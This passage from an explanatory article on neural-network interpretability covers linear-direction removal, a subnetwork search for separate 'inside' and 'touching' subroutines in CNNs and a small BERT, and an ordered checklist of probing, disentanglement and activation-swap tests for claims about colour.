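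The result could also have less interesting explanations. The method removed only the most prominent direction for each property, so the naming step could have used other directions, but removing more of them damaged every property. The naming step was also a linear classifier trained on the networks' final representations, so the test partly compares two probes. Lovering and Pavlick accept that they can't tell whether the representations or the removal method failed.

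### Looking for parts in the weights

A network could store colour in one direction but compute it separately for each shape, and swapping activations wouldn't reveal this. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) looked for separate parts in the weights. In one of their tasks, a network picks the odd one out of four images, where three of the images show one shape inside another and touching it. The network could learn "inside" and "touching" as two subroutines, or learn a single template for both.

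Researchers froze the trained network and searched for a small set of weights that could detect "inside" without the rest. They then tested this subnetwork alone and the network with those weights removed. If the subroutines are separate, the subnetwork should do well on examples that depend on "inside" and badly on those that depend on "touching", and the remaining network should show the opposite pattern. If the network learned one template, performance should drop equally on both kinds of example.

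A standard convolutional network and a small version of BERT generally showed the pattern expected from separate subroutines, though not perfectly. In a task that combined "touching" with the number of shapes, the network seemed to have a compact part for "touching" but not for number. Pretraining made the separation more consistent in language but not in vision.

The search can also produce a subnetwork that training never created, since a large network with random weights contains many possible subnetworks. Lepori and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with randomly initialised networks. All but three sets of their vision results differed significantly from this control. The positive results are better evidence of separate computation than a probe could provide, but the researchers had to specify the subroutines in advance, and the results don't show whether such networks generalise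 better to new combinations.

### An order for the tests

For a claim about colour, the tests could go in this order:

1. To show that colour is decodable, train a simple probe and test it on new pictures. The claim fails if the probe does no better than one trained on shuffled labels. If it does equally well on an untrained network, colour may be decodable, but training didn't make it so.
2. To show that colour is stored separately, estimate its component from some combinations and test it on others. The claim fails if the step from blue to red changes with the shape.
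3. To show that the network uses the component, swap it between pictures and predict the exact output. The claim fails for that component if the output stays the same while a whole-state swap changes it. If the shape changes too, the component doesn't carry colour alone. If the effect disappears when later units stay within their normal ranges, the swap worked through a route that the network doesn't normally use.
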